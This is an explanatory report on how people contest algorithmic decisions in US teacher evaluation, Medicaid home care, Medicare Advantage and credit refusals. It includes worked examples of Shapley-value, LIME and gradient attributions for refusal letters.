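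The strength of this reply depends on how many people contest. In an invented example, 400 of 10,000 automated refusals are mistaken. If 5 percent of the people refused contest, whether or not the refusal was a mistake, a reviewer gets 500 cases, 20 of them mistaken. Even a perfect reviewer would leave the other 380 mistakes uncorrected. If an employee instead had to check all 10,000 refusals before they took effect, but trusted the software too much and caught only 30 percent of the mistakes, 120 would be corrected. That is six times as many corrections, but it takes 20 times as many reviews. With a perfect reviewer, the right to contest would correct as many mistakes if 30 percent of the people refused used it. A legislature choosing between the two approaches should want to know the real figures.

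The timing of human review also matters. Under the British rules, temporary blocks like those for which the Dutch authority fined Uber would probably be lawful if drivers were informed and could get a prompt human review. A good review a week later repairs most of the damage from a refused credit card, but it may not do the same for someone who lives on daily fares or a weekly benefit, so the case for requiring human review before a decision takes effect is much stronger for them.

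## Challenges fought without an explanation of the model: teachers, home care and health insurance in the United States

California's rules do not start until 2027, and no federal law gives people a general right to have an automated decision explained. Teachers in Houston and disabled people in Arkansas nevertheless challenged decisions based on algorithms, with some success, relying mainly on the US Constitution. Its Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Property can include a public benefit or a contract for a public job. The amendment binds state agencies and school districts but not private lenders, a gap that Kaminski and Urban proposed to fill.

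Due process requires at least a chance to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". What more it requires depends partly on the risk of a mistake and on how much another safeguard would reduce that risk. A Texas school district that wants to dismiss a teacher must tell her the cause in enough detail for her to show any error in it. The information she can demand therefore depends on what she needs for her defence, much as the EU's Court of Justice later derived the right to an explanation from the right to contest.

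### A score that nobody in Houston could check

In 2011 the Houston Independent School District began to rate its teachers partly by a "value-added" score, meant to measure how much a teacher contributes to her students' test results. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a system called EVAAS. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the software compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average. The difference was then divided by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, to give an index. An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories.

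Suppose a teacher's students fall 3 points short of average growth and the standard error is 1.5. Her index, the gap divided by the standard error, is −2.00, just inside the second-lowest category. If a mistake in one student's record widens the gap to 3.03 points, her index becomes −2.02 and she drops into the lowest category. Rothstein, the teachers' expert, saw no meaningful difference between −1.99 and −2.01.

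A teacher could lose her job over the difference. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason for not renewing a contract, and it aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The union's president identified 12 members who had lost permanent contracts over low scores. All of them resigned, retired or accepted another post without going through termination proceedings, so no hearing officer examined their scores.

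A hearing might not have helped the teachers much. SAS treated its equations and code as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district, which did not check the scores it received. Teachers got a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them. Rothstein had far more access to the code than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. The district also would not promptly correct a score it knew to be wrong, because it would have had to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

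The court relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They had learned how the laboratory worked and had cross-examined its director, but the appeals court held that due process required a chance to test the result for themselves. The Houston court thought the teachers needed the same chance, through replication, which means repeating the calculation independently to see whether it gives the same answer.

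The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. The court agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but said that the proper remedy in that case was to overturn the policy. The district could not dismiss teachers because of a score from a secret algorithm. This rule is simpler than the EU's case-by-case balancing, and it gives the public body a reason to demand openness from its supplier.

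### What the teachers won and lost

The teachers' other claims failed. The argument that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers failed because a policy needs only some rational connection to a legitimate aim, and even a blunt tool can pass that test. One of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores correlate with effectiveness, if that means a teacher's impact on test results. The claim that the system was too vague failed because teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score. An equal protection claim about supervisors changing the ratings they gave teachers to match the scores also failed.

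The surviving claim was narrow, because the court used "accuracy" to mean only that working software had applied the vendor's own method to the right data. A district could presumably meet that standard with a fully reproducible score that measures teaching poorly. Germany's Federal Court of Justice similarly held that people cannot use the right of access to find out how scientifically sound SCHUFA's score is.

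The ruling only allowed the claim to go to trial, and the parties settled in October 2017. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they cannot independently test or challenge. It also paid $237,000 in legal costs. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The teachers reached the settlement without showing that any particular score was wrong, and without learning why their scores were low.

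### Checking the inputs but not the method

A year earlier, in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had upheld a prison sentence from a judge who considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Eric Loomis could dispute the answers about himself that went into the score, but the company would not disclose how it weighted them. The court found no breach of due process as long as the score did not determine the sentence, and it required the reports that judges receive to include warnings about the tool's limits.

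Houston's district had also called its score just one factor that a hearing officer might consider. The federal court did not believe this, because the district used the same score to define which teachers were ineffective. The cases thus differ legally mainly in how much the score mattered, which SCHUFA's claimants also had to prove. This distinction is fragile because a judge may not know how much a score has influenced them.

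Letting people check only the inputs is also a practical problem. They can find a wrong date or a conviction that belongs to somebody else, but the software can still calculate the wrong result from correct inputs, as it did in Arkansas.

### How Arkansas cut home care

Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled people in Arkansas to wash, dress and eat at home. For about 17 years, state nurses used their professional judgement to decide how many hours of care each person needed. In January 2016 the state gave this decision to an algorithm. The Supreme Court of Arkansas explains in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) that a nurse still asked 286 questions, but software then placed the person in one of 23 tiers. Each tier had a fixed number of hours, from 6 to 81 a week, and the nurse could not move anyone to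 another tier.

Lecher (2018) reports in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* that only about 60 of the answers counted. On a few of them, a score of 3 instead of 4 could reduce a person's care by dozens of hours a month. By May 2016 the state had cut the hours of 47 percent of recipients and raised those of 43 percent. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 hours a week to 19. She testified that she had gone without food and had been left in soiled clothing.

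The state said that the algorithm was more objective than its nurses, whose decisions it considered open to favouritism. That is a reasonable concern, and the algorithm did increase some people's care. But Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a handout by the lawyers who represented recipients, says that the state had not provided any data on how large the cuts and increases were. The handout also says that senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

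Recipients could appeal, but Lecher reports that at one point only 9 of 196 appeals had succeeded, mostly on procedural grounds. Someone who saw only that figure might have concluded that the algorithm was nearly always right.

### The recalculation that exposed the error

Ethel Jacobs was 90, had advanced dementia and used a feeding tube. The algorithm cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35. Legal Aid sued on her behalf, and her case went to trial in October 2016. Her lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked the algorithm's inventor, Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, whether he could work out the right category from a person's assessment. Fries did this for Jacobs. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation and said the state would restore her hours.

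The company running the software had installed a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes-related problems. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly to their disadvantage. The company accepted responsibility for the cerebral palsy error. Fries did not consider the diabetes omission an error, because New York used the same version, but he reported to the state that it had disadvantaged about 19 percent of recipients.

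Fries found this error without an attribution method. He had Jacobs's recorded answers and the rules, which fit on about 20 printed pages, and he compared his own result with the software's. An attribution tool applied to the faulty software would have accurately given diabetes a share of zero, and someone who knew that the rules were supposed to count diabetes might have taken that as a warning. But many answers in a flowchart have no effect on a particular person's result, so a zero alone is not suspicious. Recalculation was better evidence because it compared the software with the rules it was supposed to follow, whereas an attribution describes only the software.

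A counterfactual explanation could have helped with a different kind of mistake. If a woman learned that she would have kept ten more hours had the nurse scored her eating as 4 (extensive assistance) instead of 3 (limited assistance), she would know which answer to dispute and could ask her doctor for a statement about it.

Recalculation could not show whether people in a tier should get 19 hours or 40. The state had chosen those numbers itself and, according to the handout, had lost the data behind them. De Liban collected examples of what he called "algorithmic absurdities". In one, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. Recalculating would have confirmed that result. To see what was wrong with it, someone had to compare the rule with the person's life.

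### What the courts ordered

In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on notice, which is what the state has to tell people about a cut. Her lawyers' summary, *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), says the state had to restore her hours unless it explained in writing the specific reasons for the change. She lost her claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards for setting hours, which the judge later called "the core of the case".

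So the court did order a kind of explanation, and the state began to send people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment. These lists help someone whose nurse has recorded an answer wrongly, but they would not have revealed the faults in the software, which took a lawsuit to find. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2017), the judge halved the fees that the lawyers requested and awarded Jacobs's estate $83,787 for costs and 378.9 hours of legal work. Few people who need help with washing and eating could pay that much themselves.

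Seven other recipients sued in state court in January 2017 on different grounds. Arkansas agencies must tell the public what a proposed rule will do, but the state's notice had described a merger of two programmes and a pay increase without mentioning the algorithm. In May 2018, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the court barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly.

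The state then adopted the same method through an emergency rule. The trial court held the state in contempt, but Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) reports that the state's supreme court reversed the contempt ruling because the emergency procedure was valid. An agency that loses only because it skipped a procedural step can often complete that step and adopt the same method again.

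Arkansas later replaced the algorithm with another system, which led to new cuts and a new lawsuit. Albarado (2023) reports in *Disabled Arkansans obtain settlement program improvements in lawsuit against DHS officials* that the state paid $460,000 to settle it, including $120,000 to each of the three plaintiffs. Idaho also cut some people's home-care funds, by as much as 42 percent, and called its formula a trade secret. A lawsuit then revealed that the state had discarded most of the data behind the formula. In May 2026 the National Health Law Program announced that it had joined a lawsuit over an algorithm that it says cuts home care in Nebraska.

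### Building a system that people can contest

Landau and colleagues drew up recommendations for government systems after a workshop in January 2024 with officials, technology companies and advocates. Several would have made a difference in Houston and Arkansas:

- Tell the public before adopting a system, and tell each person how it reached her result and what she must present to contest it.
- Choose a technique that the people affected, or their representatives, can understand.
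- Test the system on real cases before using it, without leaving the people in the test worse off.
- Keep records of every version, so that the same inputs give the same result when someone challenges a decision.
- Plan from the start for abandoning the system if people cannot contest it effectively.

They also want agencies to address contestability when buying a system. In Houston, for example, the district could not show its teachers the code because it had never obtained it.

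Reproducing a decision is necessary for checking it, but not enough. The faulty software in Arkansas may well have given Jacobs 35 hours every time anyone ran it. The agency also needs a statement of the intended rules, separate from the software, and someone who can apply them. This is feasible for a 20-page flowchart. A model that learns its rules from data has no such statement, so a recalculation can only confirm that the agency ran the intended model on the right inputs.

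Landau and colleagues wanted binding federal standards to build on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A White House memorandum of April 2025 still directed federal agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, when they use AI in high-impact decisions. The memorandum does not cover school districts or state Medicaid programmes.

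They also recommend monitoring how many people challenge a system's decisions, because a high rate may be a sign of flaws. But a low rate does not mean that the decisions are sound, as figures from American health insurance show.

### Medicare Advantage: appeals that succeed but seldom happen

About 33 million Americans, most of them over 65, had Medicare Advantage plans in 2024. Private insurers run these plans, which provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme. The plans often require approval before they pay for a treatment, and some insurers use AI to review the requests.

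nH Predict, a tool used by a subsidiary of the health insurer UnitedHealth, compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, patients and their families allege that the company relied on these estimates to stop paying for care against the advice of the patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps to plan care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue.

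The contract claim, like the Houston case, does not depend on knowing why the model made a particular estimate. The plaintiffs say their policies promised decisions by medical staff, so they need evidence of who made the decisions.

The best figures cover all requests for prior approval, whether or not an algorithm played a part. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 percent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of these denials, and 80.7 percent of the appeals succeeded at least in part. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the six largest insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67 percent of appealed denials. The figures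 for the two years are not directly comparable because the 2025 data leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests.

In 2024, 81 percent of appeals succeeded, but they reversed only about 380,000 of the 4.1 million denials, or 9 percent. Another 3.6 million denials went unchallenged, and nobody knows how many of those were wrong. The share is probably well below 81 percent, since people with good cases have more reason to appeal. KFF adds that some appeals may succeed only because the first request lacked documents. If 20 percent of the unchallenged denials were wrong, that would be about 730,000 mistakes, nearly twice the number of denials reversed on appeal.

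An insurer also has a financial incentive to deny too much, because when it loses an appeal, it mostly pays for care it should have covered anyway, and when nobody appeals, it keeps the money. ACSH's *The AIgorithm That Said No*, a commentary on UnitedHealth's algorithm, argues that it would be bad faith to set a model to deny too much knowing that most patients won't appeal. Even a patient who wins may have waited for treatment or paid for a nursing home herself in the meantime.

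In Medicare Advantage, unlike in the Houston and Arkansas cases, an appeal that the insurer rejects automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Federal inspectors have suggested that this encourages insurers to look more carefully at the first appeal. That may help explain why a smaller share of appeals succeeds in Medicaid plans (47 percent) and federal marketplace plans (43 percent), where upheld denials do not automatically get an outside medical review. But the patient still has to file the first appeal. If independent reviewers also examined a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed, they could estimate how many were wrong without relying on patients to object.

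## Reasons for refused credit in the United States and how they are calculated

Unlike a patient with a Medicare Advantage plan, someone refused a loan in the United States has no general right to appeal. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires the lender to tell her the principal reasons for the refusal, and the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) lets her dispute wrong information in her credit file. But neither law requires the lender to reconsider, even if she proves that it relied on a mistake.

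### The duty to give specific reasons

In 1976, Congress began requiring lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two purposes behind the requirement. One was to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders are less likely to discriminate if they have to explain their decisions. The other was to show applicants where they fell short, so that they could improve their records or correct errors in them.

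Regulation B, which implements the ECOA, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a lender that refuses credit must either state specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. It cannot merely cite its internal standards or say that her score was too low.

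The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator in charge of these rules, publishes an official interpretation of them. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one with no obvious connection to creditworthiness. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

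The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. She can probably guess that, but would have more trouble with "age of automobile", another of the CFPB's examples.

This duty to give reasons applies whether or not the decision is automated. If a loan officer decides, the reasons must be factors that the officer actually reviewed. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but an officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. Under a rule like this, the Uber driver would have kept his claim to an explanation even though a person had interviewed him.

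### What remains of the guidance on complex models

In May 2022 the CFPB issued Circular 2022-03, which, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, required lenders to give applicants the precise reasons for a refusal even if their models were too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In effect, a lender could not lawfully use a model to refuse people if it could not explain the model's refusals.

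The sample letters in Regulation B include a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit, such as bankruptcy. A second CFPB circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), told lenders not to rely on the checklist when none of its entries accurately and specifically identified the real reason.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final", though the bureau also decided that it should not enforce or rely on the documents.

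The duties still apply because they come from the statute and Regulation B. Neither contains an exception for complex models, and the official interpretation still requires lenders to give the actual reasons. The checklist has a line marked "Other", where a lender can write a reason the form doesn't list. A lender that treated the withdrawal as permission to send vague letters would have a weak case in court. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in litigation.

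Shanklin and colleagues report that the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B in April 2026. The test had allowed challenges to lending practices that disproportionately harmed a protected group, whatever the lender intended. Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, and they still may not deliberately treat protected groups worse. But if an applicant learns that her length of residence counted against her, and suspects that this factor mostly hurts immigrants, she has lost one of the grounds for contesting it.

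### Disputing the data

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) mainly regulates credit bureaus and the reports they sell. A lender that refuses someone credit because of such a report must tell her so and name the bureau, and she can then get a free copy of the report. The official sample letter, which CustomsMobile reproduces, states that the bureau "played no part in our decision and is unable to supply specific reasons".

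If she finds an error, the procedure is:

1. She tells the bureau which entry is wrong, and the bureau has to investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days.
2. The bureau asks the company that supplied the entry to check it.
3. If the entry is inaccurate, or nobody can verify it, the bureau corrects or deletes it.
4. If the bureau keeps the entry, she can add a short statement of her side to the file.

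This procedure does not send the case back to the lender. She can show the lender the corrected report, but it may tell her to apply again. A new application can count against her, since the number of recent inquiries is one of the reasons on the official checklist.

A refused applicant may also receive two lists of reasons. When a lender uses a credit score, the FCRA requires it to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if inquiries are one of them. The CFPB says this list does not replace the lender's reasons for the refusal. A late payment might have lowered the applicant's score the most, while the lender refused her because of her income, so she needs the lender's reasons to contest the refusal.

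The right to dispute data has a large gap. Pasquale (2025), in *Data Access and AI Explainability*, argues that the FCRA fails to require disclosure of the data behind many kinds of algorithmic lending. He imagines a lender that judges applicants by the websites they visit, the food they buy and their music playlists. The lender would still have to give an applicant its principal reasons for refusing her, but there might be no credit file in which she could check them.

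### A lawsuit over scores for job applicants

The FCRA also covers reports that companies compile about people for employers. Unlike a lender, an employer that plans to reject someone because of such a report must first give them a copy and a description of their rights, so they have a chance to point out an error before the decision is final.

In January 2026 two jobseekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the hiring software company Eightfold AI to have these rules applied to its scores. In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, they allege that Eightfold combines applications with outside data, including social media profiles, and scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". They also allege that employers often discard low-ranked applicants before anyone looks at their applications, and that applicants cannot see or correct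 the data.

The FCRA applies if Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, meaning a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that Eightfold denies this, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use, which analyses information that consumers provide. The answer may depend largely on where the data come from. Eightfold looks like any other software supplier if its software only sorts what applicants submitted, but much more like a credit bureau if the software adds material from elsewhere. The CFPB had made a similar distinction in a 2024 circular, which it also withdrew in May 2025.

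No court has settled the question. The case moved from a California state court to a federal one and was still at the pleading stage in April, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) treated it as open in October.

If the plaintiffs win, a rejected applicant could have a job she never held removed from her profile. It is less clear that she could dispute the score, since a prediction can't easily be verified the way a date or a debt can. The Bavarian court that called SCHUFA's score a value judgment had a similar difficulty. She would also have no right to the employer's reasons, because the ECOA covers credit and the FCRA doesn't require employers to give reasons.

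### From points to Shapley values

The CFPB lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons for a refusal based on a credit score, and describes two acceptable methods. Both list the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. The first method uses the average among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the second uses the average among all applicants.

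Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, as in SCHUFA's new table. But in many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so the lender needs a rule for dividing the score among them. The Shapley value is a common choice.

A hypothetical lender requires a score of at least 55. It compares every applicant with a reference applicant, who scores 70. A refused applicant differs from the reference in having high debt, a recent move, and a late payment on her credit file. The lender runs its model on every combination of these three differences.

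| Differences from the reference applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| High debt | 60 |
| Short residence | 66 |
| Late payment | 58 |
| High debt and short residence | 56 |
| High debt and late payment | 40 |
| Short residence and late payment | 54 |
| All three (the refused applicant) | 36 |

Short residence always costs 4 points. High debt alone costs 10 and a late payment alone costs 12, but the two together cost 30, which is 8 more than their sum. Someone has to decide which factor gets those 8 points. The Shapley value of a factor *i* is

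$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* factors, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*. *v*(*S*) is the model's score when the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference applicant's. The difference in the large brackets is the change in the score when factor *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*.

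The late payment lowers the score by 12 points when it comes first (a third of the orders), taking it from 70 to 58, or when only short residence comes before it (a sixth). It lowers the score by 20 points when only high debt comes before it (a sixth), taking it from 60 to 40, or when both other factors come before it (a third). The weighted average change is −16. The same calculation gives −14 for high debt and −4 for short residence.

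The three values add up to −34, the gap between 70 and 36, and the method splits the 8 shared points equally between debt and the late payment. This method can appeal to lenders because it accounts for every point and does not depend on an arbitrary order.

Three factors require eight runs of the model, but 30 factors would require more than a billion. SHAP, a tool that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, makes the calculation practical by sampling the combinations or using shortcuts for models built from decision trees. It usually compares the applicant with the average over many background records rather than with a single person.

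Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo adapted the method to refusal letters in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), and the bank later filed a patent application. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the lender:

1. groups related inputs into factors that it can name in a letter, so that several measures of credit history become one reason
2. chooses an approved profile as the reference
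3. calculates each factor's Shapley value for the gap between that profile and the applicant
4. lists the factors that contributed most to the refusal

The grouping also keeps lenders from scoring impossible records. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) treats a person's card balance, credit limit and utilization (the balance as a share of the limit) as one block. If a lender replaced only the utilization, the new value would not match the balance and limit in the same record.

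In the invented case, the letter would list the late payment, debt and length of residence, without any numbers.

### When the late payment is an error

Suppose the applicant never paid late, and the credit bureau confused her with somebody else. She writes to the lender, and an employee looks up the Shapley values and adds back the 16 points. That gives 52, which is still a refusal, so the employee tells her the error made no difference.

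The employee is wrong. If the lender runs the model again without the late payment, it gives her 56 points and approves the loan.

The attribution of −16 is correct. It is the average of a late payment's effect on someone without high debt (−12) and on someone with high debt (−20). This applicant has high debt, so removing the late payment would raise her score by 20 points, 4 of which the method counted as part of the effect of her debt. This is a reasonable way to divide the whole gap between two people's scores, but someone contesting an entry wants to know what her score would be if only that entry were different.

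The lender has already calculated what the applicant's score would be without the late payment (56), without the high debt (54) and without the short residence (40). These scores are in the table because the lender needed them for the Shapley values. Only correcting the late payment would get her the loan on its own. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to include these scores in its letter, but doing so would take almost no extra work and would show her which entry was worth disputing.

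### The comparison determines what the reasons explain

In this example, the lender compared the refused applicant with someone who had none of the three problems. It could instead have compared her with other people it approves, such as someone whose only problem is high debt, who scores 60, or someone whose only problem is a late payment, who scores 58.

| Reference applicant | Score | High debt | Short residence | Late payment |
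|---|---|---|---|---|
| No problems | 70 | −14 | −4 | −16 |
| High debt only | 60 | 0 | −4 | −20 |
| Late payment only | 58 | −18 | −4 | 0 |

With the indebted reference, debt is no longer among the reasons, because the two people don't differ in it. The model and the refused applicant are the same as before, but the reasons now explain why the lender refused her when it approves others with just as much debt. With the original reference, they explain why it refused her when it approves people with no problems. Both questions are sensible and have correct answers, and nothing in the model determines which one the letter should address.

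The indebted reference happens to work well for the applicant with the false late payment. It has the same debt as she does, so adding back 20 points gives 56, the right result. But if the debt figure were also wrong, the letter would give her no reason to check it. The reference with a late payment is worse for her because the lender would list only debt and length of residence, and she might never look for the false entry that led to the refusal.

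The CFPB forbids creditors from leaving out a principal reason, but this does not solve the problem, because which reasons are principal depends partly on the comparison group. Pasquale considers the guidance on these notices underdeveloped. The choice of comparison group is a good example, because the CFPB accepts either applicants who barely passed or all applicants.

Comparing an applicant with the average can fail to explain why she was refused. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of Ruth, whose predicted chance of success is 73 percent, just below what a hypothetical bank requires. The average in the dataset is 70 percent, so her Shapley values add up to plus 3 percentage points. They explain why her prediction is slightly above average, but she wants to know why the bank turned her down. The bank could still list the factors that lowered her result, but it would have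 chosen them by comparing her with an average she already exceeds.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the pass mark. A refusal letter should explain why the lender did not approve the applicant, including where she fell short of qualifying. The Wells Fargo procedure permits such a reference, though the example given with it uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each input.

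Their argument against distant references is convincing, but many different people are close to the pass mark. The invented applicants with 60 and 58 points are both close to it, and using them as references produces contradictory letters. Averaging over several such people helps. The average for these two would be −9 for debt, −4 for residence and −10 for the late payment, so all three reasons would appear again.

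The lender still has to decide whom to include in the average. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, one applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a long-overdue debt) and was using 53 percent of her available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, her delinquency was the main reason for the shortfall. Compared with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers, and who used 27 percent of their revolving credit on average, the main reason was her revolving credit use. A lender that named only one reason could truthfully have given either.

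This freedom lets the lender choose a reference that keeps an embarrassing factor out of its letters, without changing the model or reporting a false number. An applicant cannot detect this, because the lender does not have to tell her whom it compared her with.

### How well these reasons serve refused applicants

A letter that lists only the largest Shapley values can omit the entry that someone should check. Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which a short credit history and high utilization together raise an applicant's estimated log-odds of default by 4, but neither adds anything alone. A past delinquency adds 3 by itself, and recent inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving credit history and utilization 2 each, so a letter with two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Correcting a wrong utilization figure would remove the full 4, more than correcting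 either listed reason would.

One remedy is to rank factors by how much correcting each one alone would improve the result, which in this case would put credit history and utilization first. But Shanklin and colleagues point out that this fails when a model imposes a penalty if either of two problems is present and the applicant has both. Correcting one problem leaves the penalty in place, so each gets a value of zero and the letter could omit both. They conclude that no rule suits every model, so lenders have to justify a ranking by the purpose of the letter. For an applicant who suspects an error, ranking by single corrections seems the better default, provided the lender also tests pairs of factors when no single correction changes the result.

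Sudjianto and Burakov also point out that a factor can lower an applicant's score by many points yet add little information about whether she will repay, because the rest of her record already shows the same financial stress. They therefore measure how much a factor adds once everything else is known. In their illustration, people who otherwise resemble an applicant have a 10 percent chance of default, and learning about her revolving credit raises this to 20 percent. Her odds of default rise from one for every nine repayments to one for every four, a factor of 2.25. An applicant who wants to argue that a factor deserves less weight needs this kind of figure, but Sudjianto and Burakov stress that it is not a reason for refusal in the legal sense, so a lender has no duty to disclose it.

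These studies show that attribution-based reasons can mislead an applicant even when the calculation is correct. They don't show how often this happens, since one relies on constructed examples and the other mainly on simulated credit records. Neither study tested letters on people who had been refused credit. How often applicants are misled probably depends on how strongly the factors in a lender's model interact. If the model simply adds up points, the problem of the late payment disappears, because adding back its value always gives the same result as running the model again.

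Clearer writing does not fix poorly chosen reasons, and it could introduce differences between applicants' explanations. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines explanations that a language model writes from the three largest SHAP values. The language model's instructions also include the person's protected attributes, which the decision model did not use. Two applicants with the same SHAP values could therefore receive differently worded explanations because their protected attributes differ, and one might understand better what to dispute.

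## Tests of whether attributions report what a model used

A lender defending a refusal letter in court may have to show that the attributions behind the letter describe the model it used. The EU's Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and American lenders must give their actual reasons. An expert witness could cite or repeat the tests that researchers have run on attribution methods. The best-known date from 2018 to 2022, and work from 2025 and 2026 has confirmed some of the results and narrowed others. These tests don't address whether a faithful attribution would show that a refusal was wrong.

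### LIME and gradients

Shapley values are only one kind of attribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced another, called LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case:

1. It describes the case by features that a person can understand.
2. It creates many altered versions of the case by randomly changing some of the features.
3. It runs the complex model on every version.
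4. It gives more weight to the versions that are closest to the original.
5. It picks a few features and fits a weighted sum of them to the complex model's outputs. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

LIME needs only a model's outputs, so it works with any model. But Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a model behaves very irregularly even near the case being explained, there may be no simple model that matches it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the simple model matches the complex one and reporting the result to the user. A court could ask a lender for that figure.

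Gradient methods usually need access to the model itself. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over slightly altered copies of the case. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline case to the real one, then multiplies each input's average by the difference between its real and baseline values. These methods don't suit decision trees, because a tree's output stays constant between cut-offs and jumps at them, so the gradient is nearly always zero.

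A hypothetical example shows how the methods can differ. A lender approves any applicant who scores at least 55 points. Other things being equal, an applicant's score depends on how much of her credit limit she uses.

| Share of credit limit used | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |

Between these values the score moves in a straight line. The applicant uses 60 percent, scores 50 and gets a refusal.

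- The gradient is −0.5, so each further percentage point would cost her half a point.
- LIME, in a version that works directly with numbers, also gives −0.5 if it looks only at cases very close to hers. If it gives equal weight to all six columns, it gives about −0.29.
- Integrated Gradients gives zero with a baseline of 0 percent, because the 20 points gained between 0 and 20 percent cancel the 20 points lost between 20 and 60.
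- The Shapley value is also zero if the lender compares her with someone who uses no credit.

All of these calculations are correct. But a letter based on either of the last two would not mention her credit use, even though she would have got the loan if her credit use had been 50 percent.

### Explanations of a model that has learned nothing

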